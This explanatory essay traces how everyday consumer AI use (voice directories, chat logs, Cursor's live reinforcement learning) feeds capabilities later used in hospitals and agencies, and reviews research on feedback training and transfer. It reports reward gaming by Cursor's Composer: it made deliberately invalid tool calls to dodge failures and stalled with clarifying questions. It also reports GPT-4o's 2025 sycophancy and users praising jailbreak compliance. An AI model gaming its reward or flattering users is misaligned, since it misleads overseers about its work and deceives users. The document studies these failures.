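# How low-stakes consumer AI products feed capabilities later used in high-stakes settings

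## What are low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI, and how might one feed the other?

Consumer AI products include games, photo apps, voice services, chatbots and coding assistants. Most of their errors do little harm because the user loses a minute and tries again. Similar technology is also used in hospitals, armed forces, robots and computer security, where one error can injure people or shut down an important service. Everyday use gives companies recordings, corrections, income and working links to other software, which they can use to build more capable systems. They or their customers may later use those systems in high-stakes settings.

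An early example is the free telephone directory line for local businesses later known as GOOG-411, which Google launched quietly, according to Fortt's *New Google Voice Local Search offers free 411 service* (2007). Callers spoke their request and speech recognition software looked up the listing, so if the software got a name wrong, the caller had to try again. Search Engine Land's *GOOG-411 Winds Down, Bing-411 Parties On* quotes an October 2007 interview in which Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice president, doubted that the line would make money. She said Google ran it because it needed "a lot of people talking" to train a speech-to-text model for many other purposes, including video search. According to Computerwoche's *Google to shutter GOOG-411 directory assistance service*, Google recorded the calls, and the service led to voice input on mobile phones before Google closed it in 2010.

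Speech recognition has since come into use in medical appointments. MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet on government technology, reports that more than 9,000 clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use an "ambient scribe", software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. The scribe and the phone directory share a technique, but that does not show that data from directory calls was used to build the scribe, and MeriTalk does not name the supplier. Telling a documented link from a plausible one requires defining some terms and then applying a stricter test.

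### The cost of an error

A use of AI is low-stakes if a single wrong output does little harm and is easy to undo, such as a move in a game or a drafted email. In high-stakes settings, a single error can kill people, deprive them of liberty, lose large sums of money or compromise the security of important systems.

Neither definition mentions the customer, because the same customer can use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes contexts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *The Loss of Control Playbook* with two military systems, one that transcribes archive documents and one that takes part in targeting. Only the targeting system works in a high-stakes context. Malfunctions there may be no more frequent, they say, but they are more severe, and complexity and time pressure make one failure more likely to set off others.

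Stakes therefore differ from "risk" in European law, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Risk levels*. Stakes don't depend on how reliable a system is, so a game character that talks nonsense in every tenth line is still low-stakes, and a dosing program that errs once in a million prescriptions is still high-stakes.

Whether people can undo an error depends partly on how soon the developer can correct the system. *Low stakes alignment*, by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), includes this delay in a formal definition. If ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions made before the developer can retrain the system on what has happened, then the system can do at most ρk damage before retraining. A situation is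 low-stakes if ρk is small relative to everything at stake. Christiano's goal is to keep the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, to order ρk√T. The limit on the average shortfall per decision would then shrink as 1/√T, so making a hundred times as many decisions would reduce it to a tenth. Christiano acknowledges that this is hard to prove for neural networks and relies on a heuristic argument for that part.

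As a hypothetical example, if the worst autocomplete suggestion wastes a dollar of a programmer's time and the AI developer retrains after every 100,000 suggestions, ρk is $100,000 spread over all users. If ρ is a patient's life, ρk is large however often the developer retrains.

Christiano adds a warning to the definition. Even if every big change had to happen in thousands of tiny steps, things could go badly wrong if people did not understand what the steps added up to. A single output may be low-stakes, but a billion of them together may not be.

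### One tool, two settings

Coding assistants show that the tools themselves are hard to sort into low-stakes and high-stakes groups. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described programming by asking an AI for changes, accepting them all unread, and pasting error messages back until the errors went away. He called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He used the code editor Cursor with Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

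Anthropic sells a coding tool, Claude Code, to customers including Epic, which makes hospital record systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* reports that, by Epic's own count, more than 3,700 hospitals run its software. People who are not developers account for over half of Epic's use of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*. Hain describes staff who build something over a weekend and show it to a colleague, and a pharmacist who came back with a full prototype of new functions for MyChart. More than 195 million patients use that app to see test results and write to their doctors.

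A bug in the prototype is a nuisance while only colleagues are clicking through it, but it could do harm if the same code went live and gave a patient the wrong result. Epic runs checks before release to guard against this, and Hain says AI tools now make some of those checks possible.

The VA, which runs hospitals, is a similar case. At the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), VA chief technology officer Charles Worthington testified that over 2,000 staff and contract developers were using an AI coding assistant. Training sessions listed in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Copilot resources* suggest that this is GitHub Copilot, which students and hobbyists also use. MeriTalk reports that by June 2026 a VA official put the average saving at eight hours per employee per week. All these figures come from a vendor, its customer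 or an agency describing its own programme. They are good evidence that the tools are in use, but they don't reliably measure the quality of the code.

Sometimes even the users overlap. Anthropic's *Claude Code for Healthcare* (2026) advertises an event where doctors without extensive coding backgrounds show the clinical applications they have built.

### Models, products and training

A model is a very large set of numbers, known as weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies build many products on it. A product is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters, interface and terms of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat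 interface, web access and other components. A company can change its product overnight without changing the weights, and it can use the same weights in both a homework helper and a tool for insurers.

Developers produce the weights in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gives the model broad knowledge.

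Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers may train it further on examples from one field; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output and a person or a program scores it. This score, called the reward signal, is a number that expresses how good the output was. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that outputs with high scores become more likely. Scores can reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

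According to the same survey, earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training, but since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. This shift matters for consumer products because developers can use people's reactions to a model's answers in post-training. Developers also collect feedback after release and train again, and capabilities can accumulate from one round to the next.

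### Four routes from everyday use to general capability

The first route is data. Users of a product provide speech, text, photographs or, in the game Pokémon Go, scans of public places. The developer can add these to its training data, as happened with GOOG-411.

Feedback is information about the product's own outputs. It can be explicit, such as a user's thumbs-up rating, or implicit, meaning the developer infers it from behaviour such as whether a programmer keeps or deletes a suggestion. Developers can turn either kind into a reward signal, so that many small judgements, each of little importance to the person who made it, together influence how the model behaves.

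Revenue from consumer products contributes indirectly to high-stakes capabilities. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and consumer subscriptions can cover part of that. Money is harder to trace than data because income from a chatbot may pay for a model that was not trained on data from the chatbot's users.

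Finally, affordances are the things a system can do in the world because someone has given it tools, accounts and permissions. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a model may write excellent letters but cannot correspond with anyone until someone connects it to email. They treat permissions separately. For example, a system may have the technical means to read a social media site but no authorisation to post there. Affordances turn a model into an agent, which uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Manus, a popular agent, searches the web, writes software and makes purchases online. A developer that has taught an agent to navigate an online shop has also built much of what the agent would need to operate a company's internal systems.

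### The four links and the counterfactual question

These routes describe what could happen. To show that it did happen in a particular case, four links have to hold:

1. The low-stakes use left data or money behind.
2. The developer put that data or money into a model.
3. The model improved as a result.
4. That model, or a successor, entered a high-stakes setting.

Feedback counts as data. Affordances fit the scheme less neatly, because adding a new tool doesn't change the model's weights. In such a case, the middle links apply only if the developer later trains a model on data from the tool's use.

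The second link is often the hardest for an outsider to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers disclose little about their training data, and do so inconsistently. A company's terms of use may allow it to train on customers' conversations, but that does not show that it did.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company offers a free app, without advertising, that names garden plants from photographs. Users correct the wrong names, and after two years the company holds 40 million labelled pictures. That is the first link. The company adds the pictures to the training data of its general image model and says so in a technical paper, which settles the second. For the third, its engineers train the model once with the pictures and once without them. On a test with look-alike moths, mushrooms and screws, the share of correct answers rises from 71% to 78%.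 (Researchers speak of transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another, as plants do for screws here.)

Then a hospital group buys a skin cancer detector from the same company. A separate team trained the detector from scratch on licensed clinical images, but newspapers write that a gardening app taught it to recognise tumours. The fourth link fails because the model that the garden pictures improved never entered a clinic. The revenue route fails too, because the app earned nothing.

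If the team had built the detector on the general image model, all four links would hold. Even then, the capability might have arrived about as soon without the consumer product. If a rival with no app reached 78% four months later, using pictures from public botanical collections, then the app brought the capability forward by about four months, which is a much smaller claim than the one in the newspapers.

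This counterfactual question resembles one that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise about model releases in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. In both cases the answer depends on what competitors could do anyway, and copying has become easy. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. A firm with no consumers can catch up this way, but it still needs a teacher model, which consumers may have helped to train.

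### Does a harmless domain contain the risk?

Many people tend to judge how safe an AI system is by what it is used for. A program that only suggests crossword clues cannot cause a train crash, however badly it errs. On this view, a domain limit, meaning any technical, contractual or legal measure that keeps a system to one field of use, is itself a safety measure. Low-stakes use may also make later use safer if developers learn from mistakes that do little harm. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems early and in steps. Much of the EU's AI Act follows the same logic. AI-powered games and spam filters "can be used freely", in the words of the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, while systems for diagnosis or autonomous driving must meet strict requirements.

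Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to look at the setting. A phishing email is an ordinary email that links to a malicious web page, and that page isn't shown to the model drafting the email. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They allow a few exceptions and apply the argument less strongly to accidents.

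Narayanan and Kapoor's example also supports the opposing view, that the domain of a product reveals little about the model beneath it. If nobody can separate the skill of writing honest emails from the skill of writing fraudulent ones, a product for friendly emails already contains both. A recipe chatbot may run on a model that can also write malicious code. The product limits the chatbot to recipes, but the ability is still in the model's weights, and another product can use it. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for or against either do not help. *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, but tries to structure the dispute rather than settle it, by asking how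 interventions on data, models, applications and policies compare.

The AI Act also accommodates this second view. The European Commission explains that providers of general-purpose models have their own duties, including on transparency and copyright, and that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks if a model is so capable or widely used that it may pose them. A video game built on such a model can therefore be exempt from the Act's rules while the model's supplier is still bound by them. How reassuring the label "game" should be depends on how strictly the product keeps the model in its role and on what the supplier later does with the players' conversations.

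## How does everyday use train a model, and how much does it help?

Before a chatbot conversation can change a model, the user's settings have to allow it, the company has to keep and clean the text, and engineers have to turn it into something a training algorithm can use. Companies describe the first steps in their terms of use, but they write much less about the last one and even less about how much the training improved the model.

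### From the chat window to the training set

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the terms of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links to narrower policies, and opening an account with each chatbot to record the notices shown to new users. Team members labelled the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law and extra ones for training data, and a colleague checked each person's labels.

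The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. In that notice, Amazon reserves the right to review and keep conversations to develop its services, "including AI models". Meta offered no clear way to opt out.

Companies collect more than chat text. Microsoft said it trains on data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements. Meta uses posts, photos and captions, though not private messages. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept chats indefinitely, while Google kept them for 18 months by default, or three years if a human reviewer had read them. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and addresses from users' chats before training.

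If a company says it "may" train on chats, King and colleagues count it as doing so unless it rules the practice out. This caution is sensible in a privacy study, but it does not establish the second of the four links.

Anthropic was the exception until September 2025, because it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published that August, the company asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and Claude Code sessions. After October 8, existing users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps new conversations for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if not, and it excludes deleted conversations from future training. The company describes this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues class it as training by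 default with an opt-out.

Once a user has agreed to training, Anthropic automatically separates the text from the user's ID, such as an email address, and runs tools that remove or obscure sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. Even if the user refuses, the company may still use conversations flagged for safety review, for instance to train models that detect abuse, and conversations the user submits by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

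The defaults have changed little since. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that ChatGPT improves through "further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. This covers the free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, but OpenAI exempts chats that the user marks as temporary. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, its notes on a July 2026 revision, repeats that users control whether the company trains on their conversations. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the products that collect conversations to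 improve their answers.

Unlike with its consumer products, OpenAI does not by default train on data from its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, or on data sent through its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. Those customers can choose to share their data. Anthropic's 2025 change also excluded its commercial services, including Claude for Work and Claude for Government.

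A hospital or ministry with a commercial contract normally keeps its own conversations out of training, but the model it uses may have learned from students' essays and hobbyists' code. Under these terms, consumers supply most of the conversations a developer can learn from.

### Turning reactions into a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers take a pre-trained model and train it on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. Engineers also decide how much weight each signal carries.

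The obvious signal from users is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1–3% of users are willing to give such explicit feedback. Those who do tend to hold strong opinions. Researchers have therefore turned to what users type after the model responds.

Much of this research uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the users' messages. In 26.5% of them, the user tried again and added feedback, such as a correction or a missing detail. Only 1.25% contained praise. In a labelled subset of the same collection, Wang and colleagues also found more dissatisfaction (about 12% of conversations) than satisfaction (5%).

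The crudest way to use users' reactions is to label each answer good or bad and train the model towards the good ones. A second method keeps more of the information in a complaint by having the model use it to rewrite the poor answer. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair. Training then raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original, measured against a frozen copy of the model so that the trained model doesn't drift too far from it.

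Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. They show the model its own earlier answer twice, once as it stood and once with the user's next message added to the prompt, and compare the probabilities. For each token (a word or part of a word) they calculate

A = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is the token, y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it, o is the user's next message and π is the probability the model assigns. In one of their examples a user asks for YES or NO only, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.06. Then A is log 0.1, about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to carry on after the "YES" next time. If the user's next message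 has nothing to do with the answer, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing from it.

It is also hard to decide how widely a model should apply what it learns from a user's message. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and sort them by how they should affect the model. A factual correction should change the model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy is a preference that may suit only some later answers, and a sudden request for a poem isn't feedback on the previous answer at all.

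### A new model every five hours

Cursor, the code editor Karpathy was using in early 2025, runs such a process on live customers to train its own coding model, Composer. The company explained the method in a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning).

A cycle begins when Cursor gives users a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Software in the editor records how they respond to the model's suggestions, usually within an hour of an edit. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and condenses them into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights and tests the new version to make sure that nothing important has got worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users and the cycle starts again. The process takes about five hours.

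Speed matters because feedback on an old version describes mistakes that the current one may no longer make. Cursor therefore wants the data to come from the model it is training, or a nearly identical one. Even then the signal is noisy, and it takes large batches to see any progress. A company with few users couldn't fill those batches in five hours, which gives an established product an advantage.

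Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. Edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't include the underlying rates. If these are relative changes and 70 of every 100 edits stayed before, about 71.6 would stay afterwards. This gain is modest, but it may be valuable to a company that can repeat the process several times a day. Faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Neither of the first two measures tests programming skill, since an edit can stay because nobody has noticed a bug in it.

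Composer twice learned to avoid a bad score without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures.

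The other problem was that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and without intervention the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

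Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely in live training than in simulation, but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object. This argument holds as long as users notice the failure and dislike it.

### When users reward the wrong thing

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

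In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had said in a shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

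The checks before release also relied partly on users' reactions. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, and it released the new version based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says it put the ratings into the model's reward, so this is one of the rare cases in which a developer confirms the second link for a particular kind of consumer data. The third link did not hold, because the update made the model worse. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

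In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when such errors build up over time. He retrained very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. He did this in 127 runs with simulated users, each lasting between 14 days and a year. In one environment, an online shop, the user knew whether the purchase was right. In the other, a customer service desk, the customer saw the conversation but not the company's database. The judge at the service desk classified the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

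Across 97 of the two-week runs in the shop, models whose lessons included a larger share of failed attempts tended to end up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between that share and the outcome. The models were small and the customers artificial, so we can infer little about ChatGPT from the percentages. But Kongsilp's explanation applies to models of any size: "a reaction carries no information the user did not have". A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain usually cannot check the answer and may thank it for a wrong one. Everyday feedback is therefore likely to be a poor guide to correctness on many of the questions that matter most in a clinic.

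### Style, satisfaction and ability

If consumer feedback mostly makes a model more pleasant, it adds little to what the model can do in a high-stakes setting. Several experiments help distinguish gains in pleasantness from gains in capability, at least roughly.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether knowing what users complained about helps in training a model. They took conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which people compare chatbots, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers. In one version it saw only the original request, and in another it also saw the first answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small open models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. For comparison, they tried the simple method of training models to make answers that users had praised more likely and those they had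 criticised less likely.

The models were tested on two benchmarks, both graded by another language model. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. The results below are for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praised answers promoted, criticised ones suppressed | 6.15 | 24.3 |
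| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that had drawn complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training with the user's complaint produced the best score on the short questions but the worst on the harder ones in WildBench, where the model scored lower than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. The best training data for WildBench were the stronger model's answers to random requests, which contained no feedback.

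Praise was an especially unreliable signal. In the LMSYS data, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its safety rules. Users encouraged the model when it complied, so a developer who rewarded every compliment would train it to comply again.

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reported larger gains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, using both users' follow-up messages and short profiles of each user's tastes. A judge model then compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. With the best method, Llama's win rate rose from 38.2% to 62.5% on fit with the user's personal preferences, and from 32.5% to 54.9% on overall satisfaction.

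The control experiments are more informative about ability. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test in which a judge model picks the better of two answers, the version trained with user profiles won 77.9% of comparisons, up from 20.9% for the original model. A version trained on the same requests without profiles won 77.0%. Rewrites based on users' follow-up messages scored 35.2%, against 34.7% for rewrites that ignored them. The profiles and follow-up messages each added less than a percentage point, so nearly all the improvement on this test came from practising on real requests and from the model that scored the answers.

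Jin and colleagues also report a gain in reasoning ability, with average scores rising from 26.5% to 31.8% across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, but the users in this part of the study were simulated. No open collection of real conversations about hard problems existed, so the researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had already marked the wrong steps, and generated user comments such as one saying that step 3 seemed to contain an error. The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason better from someone who points out where it went wrong. It does not show how often ordinary users do that, or how often they are right.

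Kleine Buening and colleagues did apply their method to real conversations, using 14,000 chosen because they contained a lot of feedback. They compared several models before and after. For two sizes of the open model Qwen3, the scores changed as follows:

| Test | What it measures | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Which answer a judge model prefers | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
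| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative | Creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | Mathematics and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, with right and wrong answers | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The largest gain is on the test that measures which answer a judge prefers. Knowledge scores barely change, and in mathematics and coding one model scores slightly higher and the other slightly lower. When the researchers trained the larger model on a random sample of conversations, it still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 in mathematics and coding. These experiments suggest that ordinary conversations teach a model how people want it to answer but add little to what it knows.

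The gains could be larger than these figures. All the models were small, and the conversations were mostly with systems from around 2023, because companies don't publish newer logs. Developers have far more data and can match it to the model they are training. Their users also increasingly work on long programming tasks, where a reaction may contain an error message or a failed test, which gives more information than a compliment about whether the model's work was correct.

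### Is user data decisive?

In Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, King says that society has to weigh the possible gains in capability from chat data against a considerable loss of privacy. The answer depends on what a developer would lose without that data.

Anthropic comes closest to a natural experiment. Until September 2025 it trained on consumer chats only if people had opted in, yet its models were already among those that skilled programmers chose. Karpathy was using one in February of that year. A company could therefore build a leading model without training on consumers' conversations by default. This doesn't show that Anthropic could have done so without any user data, since some people had opted in and it lists data from users and from crowd workers (people paid for small tasks) among its sources.

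Anthropic also changed its policy, which suggests that it expected to benefit. It said the data would improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and make its detection of harmful content more accurate. As far as the public record shows, it has not measured how much the data helped with any of these.

Adding more data of the same kind may help only a little. Wang and colleagues raised a 14-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 55.1 to 58.4 by training it on about 4,000 examples from conversations in which users were dissatisfied. When they used all of the roughly 11,000 examples, the best score was 58.3. For a model half the size, the larger set raised the score from 51.1 to 51.7. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a company with a hundred million users may have only a small advantage over one with ten million, at least for this type of training.

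Selection seems to matter more than volume. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a curated set that keeps only about 3% of WildChat. Jin and colleagues found that training on unfiltered rewrites improved satisfaction by 2.5 points, while training on filtered ones improved it by 23.4. Variety also helped, as data from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount from ten. A developer therefore needs a broad range of users and a good filter, which is itself a model that someone has to train.

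Most of a general-purpose model's knowledge comes from sources other than user chats. Public web text provides the breadth, and King and colleagues note that chats alone are not enough to create or sustain a leading model. Five of the six companies acknowledge using public web data in their policies. But developers say they have already collected as much English text from the web as they can, so they now pay publishers for licences and have more reason to use their own customers' data.

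Paid experts can judge whether a difficult answer is correct, which ordinary users often can't. For example, experts marked up the mathematics solutions behind the reasoning gain at Meta. But collecting more expert data requires a bigger budget, whereas user data grows as people use the product.

Developers can also train on the output of another model. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, this synthetic data helped small models more than users' feedback did, but training on an older model's output can make a newer model worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbot answers in their conversation data, some of which came from GPT-3.5, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. A company that simply trained a newer model on its old chats might get a similar result.

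In programming, the main alternative to training on everyday use is simulation. Even Cursor, with its five-hour cycle, says that coding models like Composer learn mainly in artificial environments built to resemble real work. Reinforcement learning suits coding because a computer is easy to simulate. The person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, so Cursor uses live data to fill that gap.

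Users therefore seem most valuable as a source of realistic tasks and information about what people want. By Jin and colleagues' measure, WildChat's requests are more varied than those in two widely used sets of paid annotations, and training on them helped even when it ignored everything else about the users. A developer that sees millions of real requests also knows which tasks are worth simulating and which expert answers are worth buying. A rival without a popular product can hire mathematicians and copy a stronger model's answers, but it has to guess what people will ask.

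That advantage may grow as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work, trained on the interactions of the people who do that work. Cursor could then use a method it first applied to autocomplete to train models directly on how specialists work.

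## Does skill learned in one domain carry over to others?

Cursor trains Composer on programmers' reactions to make it better at programming. Everyday use like this can matter in a hospital or a security team only if some of the improvement carries over to tasks the users never gave the model.

There are two main reasons to expect skill in one domain to carry over to others. The first is that a model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training that changes how it handles an equation also slightly changes how it handles a contract. If the same internal features, which researchers call shared representations, help with both, both improve. The second is that almost any long task benefits from the same habits, such as planning, rereading the request, checking a result and recovering from a failed command, and a model can practise these on almost anything.

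Because tasks share the same weights, training on one may overwrite what the model had learned about another, which researchers call forgetting. A model may also raise its score with a trick that works only in its training environment, as Composer did with its invalid tool calls.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Mathematics is a convenient starting point because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. The models differed in size, design and training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways.

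In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce solutions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For supervised fine-tuning, it uses the version trained on long worked solutions.

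| Test | Subject | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
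| HaluEval | Recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both models learned mathematics, but the fine-tuned one got worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table, though by very different amounts. Its gain in medicine, the subject closest to a high-stakes setting, was only 2.6 points.

The contrast probably arises because reinforcement learning starts from what the model already writes and makes some of it more likely, whereas fine-tuning shifts the model towards another model's style. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the answer and fine-tuning had changed 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a worked solution but not a resignation email.

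Some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format rather than from transfer of reasoning. A model that has had only pre-training often fails a test because it doesn't present its answer in that format, and any later training can fix this. The jump in planning from 10.7% to over 65% under both methods looks like such a case.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) by training until scores levelled off and by repeating the experiment on a larger model that was already better at following instructions. They used reinforcement learning to train each model on 3,000 examples from one domain, then tested it on all six: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and "simulation", which means predicting what a piece of code will do without running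 it.

The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it was trained on another domain. It improved much less at logic, simulation and table tasks unless it had trained on them directly. The researchers suggest that the model already knows a lot about mathematics, code and science because they are common in web text, and that training in other domains helps bring this knowledge out. It has seen few logic grids, so it has to learn those from scratch. The researchers didn't vary the pre-training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

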